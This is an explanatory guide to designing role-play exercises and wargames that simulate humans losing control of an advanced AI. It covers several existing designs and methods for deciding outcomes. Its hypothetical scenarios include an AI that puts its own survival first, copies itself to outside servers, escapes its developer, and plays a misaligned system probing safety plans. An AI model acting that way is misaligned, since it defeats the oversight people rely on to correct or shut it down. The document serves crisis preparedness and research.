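# How to design exercises that simulate losing control of an AI system

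## What a loss-of-control exercise is and which designs exist

A loss-of-control exercise is a role-played crisis about an advanced AI system that may be slipping out of human control. Participants play the people who would have to respond, such as a head of government or the chief executive of an AI company, and work through unprecedented events. Governments, research institutes and AI safety groups run these exercises to train decision-makers and to find out where existing plans would fail. Most sessions last a day or less, and some take less than two hours.

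Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the AI company OpenAI, has described one such session. A dozen people sat around a conference table. One played the US President, another played the President's chief of staff, and a third represented the entire AI safety community. Adler played the AI. The facilitator, who runs the session and guides the discussion, came from the team behind *AI 2027*, a forecast in which AI systems get so good at building better AI that superhuman AI arrives by the end of 2027. Each 30-minute round represented a few months, and the AI became more capable as the game went on.

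Before making any plans, Adler rolled dice to determine the AI's values. The roll went badly for the humans. The AI was not evil, but if it had to choose, it would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. Each player then pursued their own character's goals. Adler had to plan for an AI that was supposed to become much smarter than its player.

### Loss of control, misalignment and takeoff

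Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system whose actions matter. Definitions in the research literature are similar. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), for example, applies the term to AI systems that act with substantial autonomy and have objectives their operators cannot reliably predict, constrain or override.

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals that conflict with what its developers or users intend. Misalignment and loss of control often occur together, but a designer should distinguish them, because a misaligned system is still under control if its developer can switch it off. An exercise can also present players with a system that nobody can stop and never reveal its goals. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes exercises of this kind at RAND, an American policy research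 organisation, in which AI agents with unknown motives spread through the world's digital systems.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, partly by speeding up its own development. It limits how long the humans in an exercise have to react. Exercises often represent takeoff as one or more capability jumps, which are sudden large increases in what the AI systems in the game can do. But an exercise can also leave takeoff out. RAND's sessions are set only 12 to 18 months in the future, and participants assume that technology has not changed much by then.

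Many AI crisis exercises don't simulate loss of control. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster*, reported that leading AI companies were running war games, apparently to prepare for a political revolt against their products after an AI disaster. Lawson (2026), in *The Day After 2*, citing the news site Axios, adds that the companies think the disaster will most likely be a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. An AI system that has escaped its operators could carry out such an attack, but so could criminals whose AI system does what they ask, in which case the exercise would be about misuse.

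### The parts of an exercise

Every exercise starts with a scenario, which describes the world and its crisis to the players. Each player has a role, with interests to defend and some power to act. Any person or team that chooses an AI system's actions is called the AI player. Play proceeds in turns, which many designers call rounds, and each turn represents a period of time in the game world, such as one week or two years.

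During a turn, players confer and then choose their actions. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) lists some actions from the authors' games, including breaking up technology companies, luring AI researchers to another country and stealing a rival's secrets. The adjudicator, called an umpire in older texts, then decides whether each action works. Each decision is called a ruling. The adjudicator can be a person, a panel, a rulebook or a language model. In small games, the facilitator usually also adjudicates.

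Adjudicators can decide outcomes in several ways, and many exercises mix them. In free-form play, participants may propose any action and the adjudicator uses judgement to decide what happens. In a matrix game, a player gives reasons why an action should succeed, others argue against it, and the arguments determine its odds of success. In rules-based play, written rules, tables or dice determine the outcome.

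Larger exercises also need a control cell, the staff who hold the hidden facts, pass messages and play everyone no participant represents. Many texts call it the white cell, although some reserve that name for people who only adjudicate. The control cell also introduces injects, which are news or events that arrive during play, such as a leaked memo or a power cut.

In the games that Avin and colleagues describe, a debrief immediately follows play. The facilitator reveals whatever was secret, players assess how well their characters met their own goals, and anyone can object to how a particular action turned out. The designers consider this step crucial because it exposes the facilitator's biases and gaps in knowledge. Although the game is over by then, the debrief can still change what people conclude from it.

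Two common names for these exercises are "tabletop exercise" and "wargame". A tabletop exercise is a discussion-based simulation in which people in assigned roles respond to an unfolding crisis. A wargame is a simulation in which players' decisions change later events, and it need not involve war. Adler's session was both, but RAND's sessions are tabletop exercises and not really wargames, because RAND prepares the second turn in advance.

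### Five designs

*Intelligence Rising* is the oldest of the five designs here. Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge conceived it after a three-person role-play in 2017, and the charity Technology Strategy Roleplay now oversees it. According to CSER's page on the game, it lasts about four hours and typically has 4 to 12 players, and each round covers two years. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reports on 43 games, usually with 8 to 12 players. The standard format has two government teams and two technology company teams. Nobody plays the AI, which the teams develop, and the facilitator decides how safe an advanced system turns out to be. The facilitator also rules on the teams' free-form actions, while more formal rules govern research.

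The AI Futures Project, the group that published *AI 2027*, runs the exercise that Adler joined. It needs about a dozen players and can take more than six hours. One person plays the AI, with randomly drawn goals, and the facilitator rules on what happens. The group also plays variants, including one in which the US government is unusually worried about AI and leads an international pause in development, and another in which China is the worried government.

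RAND's Day After AGI series has a narrower setting. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do any intellectual task a human can.) Ten to 16 participants play a meeting of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the US President in a crisis. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. An expert briefs the participants, who discuss what to recommend. They then get a second briefing with worse news and discuss again. The exercise takes two hours. There is no AI player and there are no rulings, because the participants' recommendations don't change the prepared scenario. RAND is interested in the discussion itself, so notetakers record which facts participants try to establish and which capabilities and plans they wish the government had. Smith and colleagues describe four runs of one scenario in 2025,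 with some current and former officials among the players.

D. Scott Phoenix, an AI entrepreneur, designed *The Endgame* for an audience that included AI executives and tested it in Berkeley, California. It is much larger and faster than the other designs. Around 40 players form small teams and play three rounds in about an hour and a half, while a game master runs the game and decides all outcomes. OpenAI, Anthropic, the Chinese government, investors and the general public each have a team, and three people play "The AI". The rules are light so that newcomers can learn them quickly, but this left some players at the Berkeley test unsure whether the AI team represented an independent superintelligence or humans abusing a powerful model, which is the difference between loss of control and misuse.

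*The Treacherous Turn* is a downloadable role-playing game in which the players together portray a single misaligned AI and the game master controls the humans who try to stop it. A small independent team developed the game from a project that Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, had mentored. Kokotajlo (2023) argues in *The Treacherous Turn is finished! (AI-takeover-themed tabletop RPG)* that thinking from the misaligned system's point of view is a valuable way to look for weaknesses in safety plans. In the introductory scenario, the AI was built to play games and now scores points for expressions of human happiness. The game has far more written rules than *The Endgame* and comes with a web tool that tracks time and dice rolls.

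| Design | Organiser | Players | Length | Who plays the AI | What decides outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Intelligence Rising* | Technology Strategy Roleplay, with origins at CSER | Usually 8–12 | 4–5 hours | Nobody | Facilitator's judgement, with rules and dice for research |
| AI Futures Project exercise | AI Futures Project | About 12 | 6 hours or more | One player | Facilitator's judgement |
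| Day After AGI | RAND | 10–16 | 2 hours | Nobody | Prepared scenario, no rulings |
| *The Endgame* | D. Scott Phoenix | About 40 | About 1.5 hours | A team of three | Game master's judgement |
| *The Treacherous Turn* | Any group that downloads it | A small group and a game master | Up to the group | All players together | Written rules, dice and game master's judgement |

### Where the methods come from

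The methods descend from military training. Avin and colleagues trace serious role-play to Prussian wargames of the late 18th century. In the best-known Prussian rules, published by the officer Georg von Reisswitz in 1824, an umpire used tables and dice to calculate losses from each exchange of fire. Many officers found this slow and rigid. By the 1870s reformers such as Julius von Verdy du Vernois wanted umpires to stop using most of the tables and rule from experience, which sped up play but made the result depend on the umpire's judgment. Policy games, in which the players are governments in a political crisis, have mostly followed the reformers, since nobody has a reliable table for how an ally will react to an ultimatum. By the 1960s researchers were gaming nuclear catastrophes, and RAND's AGI series draws on an older RAND format called the Day After. *Intelligence Rising* moved in the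 opposite direction from the Prussian reformers, starting as pure free-form play and later adding set roles, resources and rules. According to CSER, this made sessions more consistent and required less expertise from the facilitator.

### Three aims that compete

Designers want an exercise to be realistic, and it has to be playable by busy people who may never have done anything like it. Its results should also come from what the players do rather than from what the organisers already believed. Improving one of these qualities tends to make another worse.

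Gruetzemacher and colleagues consider wargames that last several days the best at modelling complicated interactions, but these can take a year or longer to plan. RAND chose a two-hour exercise with no preparation so that it could repeat it with many different groups. It is unclear how much a short session loses, and the two accounts that follow are impressions. Ross Gruetzemacher, a co-creator of *Intelligence Rising*, said in Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* that the team had spent a lot of time on a shorter version and that "it just doesn't work", although a version of about three hours does exist. At least one person who played both *The Endgame* and the AI Futures Project exercise felt they had learned about as much in 90 minutes as in six hours.

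Games that are easy to learn usually have fewer rules, so more depends on the person who makes the rulings. Teams in *The Endgame* had no explicit limit on what they could do in a turn, so they had to guess what the game master would allow. More rules would help with that, but the person who makes the rulings often writes the rules too. The facilitators of *Intelligence Rising*, for example, helped to design it, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the facilitators push its stories in particular directions, both explicitly and implicitly.

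Greater realism does not necessarily reduce the organisers' influence either. There has been no full-scale loss of control to compare a game with, so each added detail about how a rogue AI behaves is another assumption by the designer. Lawson complains that the news media treat disaster scenarios as evidence that the threat is real, and organisers can make a similar mistake with their own results. RAND's exercise has no rulings for a facilitator to bias, but the organisers still decided what participants knew. They withheld the attacker's identity in the first turn, so participants predictably stressed the need to identify attackers quickly. A more informative finding is that participants wanted to work with China if a rogue AI was responsible and to confront China if China was, and thought the US could not prepare for both at once. But RAND had also supplied the courses of action they were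 discussing.

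## Setting the purpose and the level of detail

Each added detail brings another assumption, so the exercise's purpose should justify including it. Avin and colleagues describe identifying the objective as the first task in planning a game. CIDRAP's *Designing, conducting, and evaluating tabletop exercises*, a guide from an infectious disease research centre at the University of Minnesota, similarly recommends choosing the objectives and then writing a scenario that serves them. Most loss-of-control exercises aim to teach, rehearse a response, explore possible futures or compare policies, and each aim calls for a different model of the world.

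### What each purpose requires

A teaching exercise has to get one or two causal relationships right and can simplify almost everything else. If the lesson is that competition pushes AI companies to skip safety tests, the game needs at least two companies, a reward for finishing first and a disadvantage to testing, but it doesn't need a realistic legislature. However, players may also absorb the simplifications. An article in War Room, the online journal of the US Army War College, warns that a wargame typically teaches the model it is built on, which may not be the best one available. *Intelligence Rising* has this problem with its timeline, since the game assumes fairly rapid AI progress, partly for drama. Its designers tell players about this bias in every debrief.

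Participants rehearsing a response need the real plan, the real chain of command and roughly the information they would have in a crisis. UK Government guidance on exercises lists familiarising people with existing response plans and command structures among the typical uses of a tabletop exercise, and a designer can do that without modelling the economy or a rival's strategy. But many of the plans for loss of control don't exist. Participants in RAND's exercises wanted a plan for finding compromised systems, tracking them and shutting them down, and Smith and colleagues report that participants thought the United States had not done the thinking needed to write one. If there is no plan to rehearse, the exercise is exploratory, even if it was meant as a rehearsal.

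In an exploratory exercise, players must be free to do things the designer did not expect. Opponents with conflicting goals also help, because people are bad at predicting a conflict by thinking about it alone. Avin and colleagues cite research in which experts and novices both forecast poorly when they imagined themselves in someone else's position. Groups that took on the roles and interacted came much closer to the decisions the real parties had made. An exploratory game can be vague about budgets and other quantities, but it is hard to say afterwards what it found. A single free-form session of *Intelligence Rising* often touched on five or more topics, which might range from espionage to unemployment, and the designers had trouble finding patterns across sessions.

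Comparing policies is the most demanding purpose. The game has to represent whatever would make one policy work better than another, and the organisers have to run it many times while changing only the policy. RAND's four runs don't meet this standard, and RAND doesn't claim they do. The team changed the scenario slightly between runs to sharpen the discussion. The groups also differed, with mostly analysts in the first run and only current or former officials in the fourth. RAND plans to judge which policies are best once it has enough runs of the same scenario.

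*Designing and conducting tabletop exercises to assess public health preparedness* (2007) describes how running a large number of exercises overturned an initial assumption that one exercise could serve several purposes. It concludes that an exercise can have secondary objectives, but that one objective must have priority. For example, if participants settle on a flawed response during training, the facilitator should pause and help them rethink it, but in an evaluation of how well they would cope, the same help would bias the result. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give *Intelligence Rising* two purposes: exploring plausible futures and raising awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. These can also conflict, because a facilitator who wants players to leave worried about AI has a reason to rule in favour of disaster.

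### From a question to a short list of variables

Once the purpose is clear, the designer can decide what to model by first writing down the question, then listing the decisions players must face, and then keeping only the variables that would change those decisions.

The question should fit in one sentence and contain a choice. "How should governments respond to rogue AI?" is too broad to exclude anything. "Should a government order a lab to shut down a model?" is much better because it suggests who needs to take part. The later version of *Intelligence Rising* started from seven such questions, and some of its rules correspond directly to them. One question was how companies balance risky basic research against profitable products, so players divide a limited supply of AI researchers between the two. Another was why actors keep research secret, so players can pursue each project in public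 or in private.

A decision belongs on the list if sensible players could disagree about it. This check also helps find roles with too little to decide. *The Endgame* originally had a European Union team, but its players had few decisions to make and the team was removed. The designer should also write down what happens if nobody takes an expected step. *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education* (2026) describes exercises that stall because trainees miss an action the designer considered obvious, and recommends having a second designer who can challenge the first one's ideas.

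The designer can decide whether to include a variable by imagining it at two different values and asking whether any player would choose differently. A president who is considering a shutdown order would probably make the same choice whether a lab owns 100,000 or 200,000 chips, so the exercise can leave out the number of chips. It must specify whether copies of the model are already running abroad, because that makes a large difference to the president's decision.

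This test is only as good as the designer's understanding of the problem, which is a serious limitation for exploratory games. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) cites a warning from the wargaming scholar Stephen Downes-Martin that methods which assume we already understand a situation prevent us from discovering anything new about it. A trial run helps, especially if someone writes down every fact players ask for. In all four of RAND's runs, participants wanted to know whether the government could shut down particular robots, vehicles and infrastructure controls without shutting down everything. They also asked how the emergency measures would affect the economy and society. A designer who had left out either of these would know from the questions to add it.

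### How much realism players need

The three steps tend to produce a sparse exercise, and a designer may worry that players won't take it seriously. The most direct evidence on this is expert opinion. *Expert-derived recommendations for designing and facilitating tabletop crisis exercises* (Wallace, Bollfrass and colleagues, 2024) reports a Delphi study, in which panel members answer questions over several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's answers. A panel of 16 researchers and professionals identified 40 features of discussion-based crisis exercises in the first round and had reached consensus on 29 of them after two more rounds.

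The experts agreed that clear objectives, good facilitation and a good debrief were critical. They also agreed that an exercise could achieve its aims without high fidelity, meaning close resemblance to the real thing. They disagreed about how much say the sponsor should have, how actively facilitators should be involved and how far to hold participants accountable for their performance.

The study, published in *Safety Science* in 2025, polled experts instead of running a test, because exercise designs are difficult to compare experimentally. Its finding concerns discussion-based exercises, so it applies quite directly to RAND's format but less clearly to a wargame, where the adjudicator needs some model of the world to decide what an action achieves.

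*AEGIS* (2026), a paper on cyber defence exercises, distinguishes engineering fidelity (technical accuracy) from psychological fidelity (whether participants find the situation believable). Drawing on earlier research, it concludes that psychological fidelity matters more for learning, and that people can learn well from crude simulators that make the same mental demands as the real task. Its questionnaire asks participants whether the adversary's strategy felt real and whether each action followed logically from the previous ones. By this standard, players in a loss-of-control exercise need to find the model's behaviour coherent, but don't need to know how it copied itself to another server.

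*Building Resilience in Immature Organisations Against Cyber Crises Through Immersive Training* (2026) reports that elements added only to make a simulation look real can burden participants and lead them to investigate things unrelated to the crisis. The same project still had to match its simulation to participants' actual working context, so this finding is not a reason to use generic scenarios.

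A designer should hesitate to remove details that show the harm done to people. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) cites a hypothesis by Emery that highly abstract, computer-assisted wargames are more likely to escalate, even to nuclear use, because they hide the ethical consequences of conflict. This is only a hypothesis, but including such details takes little effort. RAND's first briefing, for example, needs only one sentence and no extra rules to inform participants that the cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles.

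### The dispute over resources and length

*The Endgame* has no resource system. The OpenAI team can release a new model, and the Chinese government can launch a cyberattack, just by announcing it. A game designer who played the Berkeley test argues that actions should use limited resources, and proposes five: chip fabrication, infrastructure, computing power, talent and capital. The designer thinks these limits would make the game more educational, more useful as evidence and more fun.

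The complaint is fair, but five resources are a lot for a 90-minute game. With 13 teams of three, the game master would have to update 65 balances in each half-hour round, as well as decide what every action achieved. *Intelligence Rising* tracks much less. Its main resource is talent, and each unit assigned to a project gives the team one die to roll for success. A company with six units could put four into research and two into a product, then roll four dice for the first and two for the second. The designers added this rule to study competition under scarcity. They also combined many side effects of AI, including its potential to distract governments from inequality and climate change, into a single measure of global instability called "world chaos".

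Even this lighter system confused players. The number of research options grew quickly as new technologies became available, and players responded by choosing at random, settling for the first acceptable option or fixing on one distant technology. Avin and colleagues think the confusion may be partly realistic, since real decision-makers could also face too many options if AI speeds up AI research. That is a good reason to keep it in a game about research strategy, but it would only use up time in a game about whether to shut down a model. It is sensible to start with one resource, chosen because the question the game explores involves a shortage of it.

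Similarly, a longer exercise may not be more instructive. The participant who found *The Endgame* about as instructive as the much longer AI Futures Project exercise complained that both depended on quick, improvised rulings, and wanted a simulation that responded more accurately to creative strategies. The Long Game Project's *EA orgs need to tabletop more* recommends starting with two to three hours and repeating short exercises regularly, but the organisation sells such exercises and so has a financial interest in recommending them.

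The right length for an exercise probably depends on whether consequences need time to build up. RAND's exercise simulates a single meeting, which could plausibly last two hours. RAND also wanted participants with varied expertise, because nobody knows which kinds an AI crisis will require, and busy people are more likely to attend a short session. *Intelligence Rising* follows competition over many years, and a shorter session would cut off the later rounds, where early choices have their effects.

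### One question, two designs

Participants in an exercise might have to decide whether a government should order a lab to shut down a model. In this invented scenario, the lab reports that its newest model, which hospitals and banks already rely on, may have tried to copy itself to outside servers. The government can order a shutdown, ask the lab for narrower restrictions or wait for more evidence. Its choice could depend on how strong the evidence is, whether copies exist elsewhere, what stops working if the model goes offline, and whether the government has the legal power to order a shutdown.

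The two-hour version follows RAND's format. Twelve participants play the president's advisers. After a 10-minute introduction, they get a 15-minute briefing with ambiguous evidence and talk for 35 minutes. They then learn in a 10-minute update that a copy of the AI is running abroad, talk for another 35 minutes, and spend the last 15 on a debrief. At the end of each discussion, every participant writes down a recommendation and the one fact that would reverse it. That fact may be more useful than the recommendation. According to Epstein, Downes-Martin considers it a basic error to treat players' decisions as a game's main output, because the reasoning behind them is what is worth keeping.

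The full-day version has the same 12 people in three teams: the government, the lab and a rival government. They play six 45-minute rounds, and the facilitator rules on their actions. The other three and a half hours go to a briefing, lunch, breaks and a one-hour debrief. The lab can now comply, stall or go to court, and the rival can offer to host the model. The only resource is the government's three technical teams. In each round, each technical team can inspect the lab, hunt for copies of the model or help hospitals manage without it. RAND's participants worried that AI talent is concentrated in private companies, so a shortage of government experts is worth modelling.

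| | Two hours | Full day |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 12 advisers to one government | Three teams of four |
| Variables | Evidence, copies, disruption, legal power | The same, plus the rival's response and three technical teams |
| What happens after an order | The prepared update | The lab and the rival respond, and the facilitator rules |
| Best suited to | Finding out what officials would need to know | Exploring how an order could fail |
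| Main loss | Nobody learns whether the order works | Few repeats, and many rulings by one person |

The short version leaves out the lab's ability to resist. Also, if the advisers recommend an immediate shutdown, they get the same update anyway and may conclude that their choice didn't matter. Preparing two updates, one for each decision, would reduce this problem with little extra work.

The long version can be run fewer times. One full day with 12 players takes 96 hours of participants' time, enough for four short sessions with 48 different people. The long version also gives the facilitator far more influence. If each team takes two actions per round, the facilitator makes 36 rulings, and a facilitator who believes that labs usually obey governments will produce a day in which the lab obeys. Senior officials are also less likely to give up a whole day, so the person playing the president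 may know less about the job.

The short version is better for comparing policies. Half the groups could have a law that clearly authorises the order and half could have no such law, with everything else the same. This would show whether the law changes what advisers recommend, but not whether a lab would obey the order. An organiser who can run only one full-day exercise could run the short version first and use the participants' questions to decide what the long one should model.

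## Choosing free-form, matrix or rules-based play

The full-day shutdown exercise requires one facilitator to make 36 rulings. The facilitator can decide each one by judgement, the players can argue over the odds, or the designer can write rules that settle most of them in advance. This choice affects how freely players can act, how long each turn takes, and whose beliefs about AI decide the outcome.

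### Rigid, semi-rigid and free adjudication

The standard terms come from the US Naval War College's *War Gamers' Handbook* (Burns, DellaVolpe and colleagues), which classifies adjudication by how much freedom the adjudicator has. Rules-based play uses rigid adjudication, in which predetermined rules, data and procedures settle every result, as in chess. Free-form play uses free adjudication, in which the adjudicator relies on professional judgement and experience, like a judge at an art show. In semi-rigid adjudication, the lead adjudicator starts with the result the rules give but can modify or overrule it.

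Suppose a lab tries to disconnect its newest model from the internet. A rigid rulebook might give this a 60 per cent chance of success, and the player would roll percentile dice, which produce a number from 1 to 100. A semi-rigid adjudicator could start from the same 60 per cent and reduce it to 40 because the lab had let the model manage its own network. A free adjudicator would just decide what happens, with or without dice. (All these numbers are invented.)

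Burns and colleagues define the semi-rigid override as a change to the outcome, which could mean taking away a success that a player has just rolled. In Epstein's version, the adjudicator adjusts the odds before the roll, which is much easier to defend.

Rigid adjudication leaves less room for the adjudicator's bias but can limit flexibility. Free adjudication is simpler and more flexible, and the Naval War College often uses it because strategic games depend heavily on expert judgement. But it may be less consistent. Epstein found that AI adjudicators contradicted themselves more often without a rulebook, although the test involved no human adjudicators.

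The handbook also distinguishes closed adjudication, in which the adjudicators decide without the players, from open adjudication, in which the players work out the result together in a facilitated discussion. It uses the same two words for whole games. A game is open if all players have the same information and closed if each player knows only what they realistically would, so an exercise in which the AI's goals are secret is a closed game. Open adjudication is awkward in a closed game because a player may have to reveal a secret to win an argument.

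### A matrix game, step by step

Matrix games are close to open adjudication, since the players supply the reasons that a free adjudicator would otherwise have to think of alone. Tom Mouat, a British Army officer, has run them since 1988. The procedure that Mouat (2020), in *Practical Advice on Matrix Games*, recommends would work like this for the disconnection:

1. The lab's player states one action with a measurable result: the lab cuts the model off from the internet, and by midnight no data is leaving its servers.
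2. The player gives reasons why this should work. The lab owns the building, and its engineers have practised the procedure.
3. Other players give reasons why it might not. The engineers rely on the model to manage the network, and a cloud company hosts part of it under a separate contract.
4. The facilitator or the group turns these reasons into odds. If nobody has a serious objection, the action succeeds without a roll.
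5. The player rolls dice against the odds.
6. The facilitator announces the consequence, which becomes an established fact in the game. If the roll fails, the reasons against it provide an explanation. For example, the cloud company's servers may have stayed online.

Each player normally gets one action per turn, because the game is partly meant to show what players think matters most. The facilitator has to stop players from repeating a reason in different words, and may give one compelling reason twice the weight of two or three weak ones combined. Mouat recommends working through a couple of practice arguments before the game starts.

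Players can use established facts as reasons for later actions. They can also rely on reasonable assumptions, such as trained police being able to handle unarmed protesters, but they must establish more ambitious claims through a successful action first. This restraint is useful in an AI crisis because someone playing the AI can't build a plan on the model's ability to talk any engineer into helping it without first establishing that ability.

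Players should also reach agreements with each other by negotiating directly, rather than through arguments. If someone is playing the President, a lab that wants the President's permission should ask that player. Mouat leaves time for such negotiations between turns.

Actions also need careful wording when some facts are hidden from the players. If the control cell has decided that a copy of the model is already running abroad, the lab can't contain the model by disconnecting its own servers, so the players' estimate of whether it can "contain the model" is irrelevant. The action should therefore describe an event, such as cutting a connection, and the control cell should work out privately what the event achieves.

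### Settling an opposed argument

Mouat describes five ways to settle an argument when both sides have given good reasons. The simplest is for an umpire to listen and decide. This helps when players know little about the subject, or when the organiser wants to steer the game towards a lesson, but the result can feel scripted. Another option is to talk until everyone agrees. That can take a long time, so Mouat suggests that players try to agree on the odds and then roll dice.

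An expert panel can also decide outcomes or set their odds. Mouat would use one only for technical subjects such as cyber operations, because role-play has predicted conflicts between people better than experts have. Experts could judge whether a lab's engineers would be able to find every network connection, but it is better to let the players decide whether the chief executive would allow the engineers to disconnect a profitable product.

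Mouat calls the fourth method weighted probabilities. The player rolls two six-sided dice and needs a total of at least 7, adding 1 for each strong reason in favour and subtracting 1 for each strong reason against. When the reasons balance, the chance of success is 58 per cent, which is deliberately better than even to keep the story moving. One extra reason in favour raises it to 72 per cent, and one extra against lowers it to 42 per cent. The method is quick, but whoever decides which reasons count as strong has a lot of influence.

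The fifth method is estimative probability, which Mouat recommends for analytical games and games about high-level policy. After hearing the arguments, everyone in the room, including people who have no role in the game, chooses a probability without discussion. They all reveal their estimates at once, so nobody can copy a senior colleague. The facilitator combines the estimates into one figure, and the player rolls against it.

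Mouat's 2020 guide favors the most common estimate or the median (the middle estimate when they are ranked), because neither requires lengthy arithmetic. According to Epstein, the 2023 edition uses the median in groups of fewer than about twenty, to limit the effect of extreme estimates. It also recommends recording the spread, since disagreement can be a finding.

Suppose five people estimate the chance that the lab cuts the model off from the internet, and write 30, 40, 50, 70 and 80 per cent. The median is 50. The lab's player rolls 46 on percentile dice, and the lab succeeds because the roll is no higher than 50. The group couldn't have used the most common estimate here, since all five are different.

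The median makes it hard for one person to distort the odds by exaggerating. If the person who wrote 80 had written 100, the median would still be 50, whereas the average would have risen from 54 to 58. Who gets to vote also matters. If the 80 came from the lab's own player and the facilitator excluded it, the median would fall to 45 and the same roll of 46 would fail. Mouat warns that competitive players may vote for themselves and suggests that they may need to be barred from voting on their own actions. Whichever rule the designer chooses, players should hear it before the first vote.

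The spread here is 50 percentage points. Five people who all wrote 50 would have produced the same median, but their agreement would mean something different. The facilitator should ask the people who wrote 30 and 80 to briefly explain their estimates. One of them may know something about cloud contracts that nobody else does, and that could be more useful to the organisers than the result of the roll. A narrow spread, however, doesn't show that a ruling is reliable. When Epstein tested a panel of AI adjudicators, the spread of their estimates did not predict which rulings were fragile.

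Wording affects these estimates too. Mouat advises always stating the chance of success, because people perceive a 70 per cent chance of success differently from a 30 per cent chance of failure. Mouat (2025) adds in *Dice, Risk & Adjudication* that English has no adjective that most people take to mean a 30 per cent chance. When a player calls something "impossible", the facilitator should ask for a number.

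Some officials refuse to roll dice, which they associate with children's games. Mouat invites them to make an argument that everyone agrees cannot fail. If that doesn't work, players can vote "agree", "disagree" or "not sure" on whether the action succeeds. When the majority is narrow, many unsure votes suggest a marginal effect that few people care about, while hardly any suggest a divisive result, and a player might exploit the backlash later. Voting could work well for the public's reaction to a shutdown, where strength of feeling may matter more than simple success or failure.

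### How *Intelligence Rising* added structure

For its first two years, *Intelligence Rising* was almost entirely free-form. Avin and colleagues report that players chose their own roles and could try anything they had time for. The facilitator decided the results, sometimes with a random number generator. The results therefore depended heavily on the facilitator's "world model", which the team tried to keep accurate by following research on AI and AI strategy.

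In one of these games, three players acted as the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. By 2035, unemployment in the game was 17.1 per cent, but most people were content because of a universal basic income and other social services. The *New York Times* had confirmed that AGI existed, and its sources' confidence that the system was safe ranged from 25 to 75 per cent. China was preparing to build a small city on Mars. The facilitator had decided how technology progressed and what effects the players' actions had, so another facilitator might have produced a very different 2035 from the same decisions.

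In 2019 the team made the game semi-structured during a five-day workshop in Oxford. Eight players now had fixed roles: the president and defence chief of the United States and of China, and the chief executive and head of AI research at Alphabet and at Tencent. A "technology tree" specified which discoveries had to come before others, and cards listed each product's effects and the technology it required. Dice determined whether research succeeded.

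Political actions remained free-form, but each team could take only two per turn, according to Gruetzemacher and colleagues. Each team also had numerical scores for its budget and its "soft", "hard" and "cyber" power, which the facilitator used when ruling on political actions. The game was therefore a hybrid that used rules for research and guided judgement for politics.

The main benefit of the structured games was that the designers could compare them. They had struggled to find patterns in the free-form sessions, but after 43 structured games the three main facilitators identified 12 recurring themes. For instance, companies often emphasised safety to governments while giving it a lower priority internally, and teams often reached the most advanced level of AI at the same time.

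These patterns are useful but not especially strong evidence about the real world. Some may come from the rules; players may have competed for AI researchers, for example, because the game made research capacity a central resource. The comparison also relied partly on memory, because the facilitators had completed a record form for only 17 of the 43 games.

The added structure narrowed the range of stories. The free-form games had included militaries, health agencies, weapons companies, campaign groups and the United Nations, and had explored subjects from religion to social robots. The structured game focused on two governments and two large companies. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that small startups were behind much of the most innovative AI, but the structured game included startups only as shock events.

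Under the new rules, facilitators still made the judgement that matters most in a loss-of-control exercise, which is how safe an advanced AI system is. They made it in slightly different ways, and they also differed over how to handle the nationalisation of a company. An organiser who wants to compare loss-of-control sessions should therefore standardise those two rulings before adding more detail to the technology tree.

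### How each method copes with an AI crisis

Rules work best when designers have data, such as Mouat's example of a marksman who hits the target more than 80 per cent of the time. Designers have no comparable record for an advanced AI system trying to escape its developer. Downes-Martin (2013), in *Adjudication*, argues that common adjudication methods become unreliable for novel problems with little experience or data, such as information warfare or a regional nuclear conflict. Mouat calls politics, influence and cyber operations "unmeasurable", and a loss-of-control crisis could easily involve all three.

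Any rule about escape therefore depends on somebody's theory of how escapes happen. Small changes to a guess can also have large effects over a whole game. If a rule gives the model a 20 per cent chance of escaping in each of six rounds, it will escape in 74 per cent of games, compared with 47 per cent if the chance is 10 per cent. Players who see the model escape in most sessions might conclude that containment rarely works, when the result mostly reflects the number the designer chose. But a written rule lets anyone see the number, object to it and run the game again with another one.

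Free rulings handle surprises better, but they can overload the person making them. *The Endgame* has 13 teams and half-hour rounds, so even one action per team would leave the game master little more than two minutes for each ruling. *thoughts on ai safety megagame design*, by a game designer who played the Berkeley test, describes how the team representing the public spent two rounds grumbling and then launched some kind of coup against the US government. The conflict was still unresolved when the game ended. Overload probably also explains another player's complaint about quick, improvised rulings.

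More adjudicators can help. For games played in separate turns, Burns and colleagues recommend a trained adjudication team and something constructive for players to do while they wait. If a smaller exercise doesn't have enough experts for this, limiting the number of actions is more practical. In *Intelligence Rising*, four teams with two political actions each require eight such rulings per turn, which is still a lot for one person but far more manageable than an unlimited number.

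Matrix games share this work among the players, but the odds then reflect what people in the room already believe. The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) often uses matrix games and thinks good design can address many of their problems, but its *Beyond the Matrix* (2023) warns that estimative probability can reinforce groupthink and that games tend to drift towards subjects the players know well. Matrix games also reward people who argue confidently in public, so the most senior or expert person can dominate the discussion.

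These observations come from practice, not experiment, but groupthink is a particularly serious concern for AI exercises. Five of the 43 *Intelligence Rising* games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members are often very interested in AI risk. Players who have read the same forecasts might all put the chance of an escape at 80 or 90 per cent, while officials who have never considered the possibility might agree just as closely on 10 per cent. Simultaneous voting would stop players from copying each other during the game, but it would not change the beliefs they arrived with.

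Mouat argues for collecting many estimates partly because research shows that groups can forecast better than individuals. Researchers could check those forecasts against what later happened, but nobody can yet check an estimate of how a full-scale loss of control would unfold. Mouat also says that a group needs diverse and independent opinions to do well, so designers should invite people who disagree about AI, as well as people from different professions. Putting the same action to two different groups and publishing both medians would be informative.

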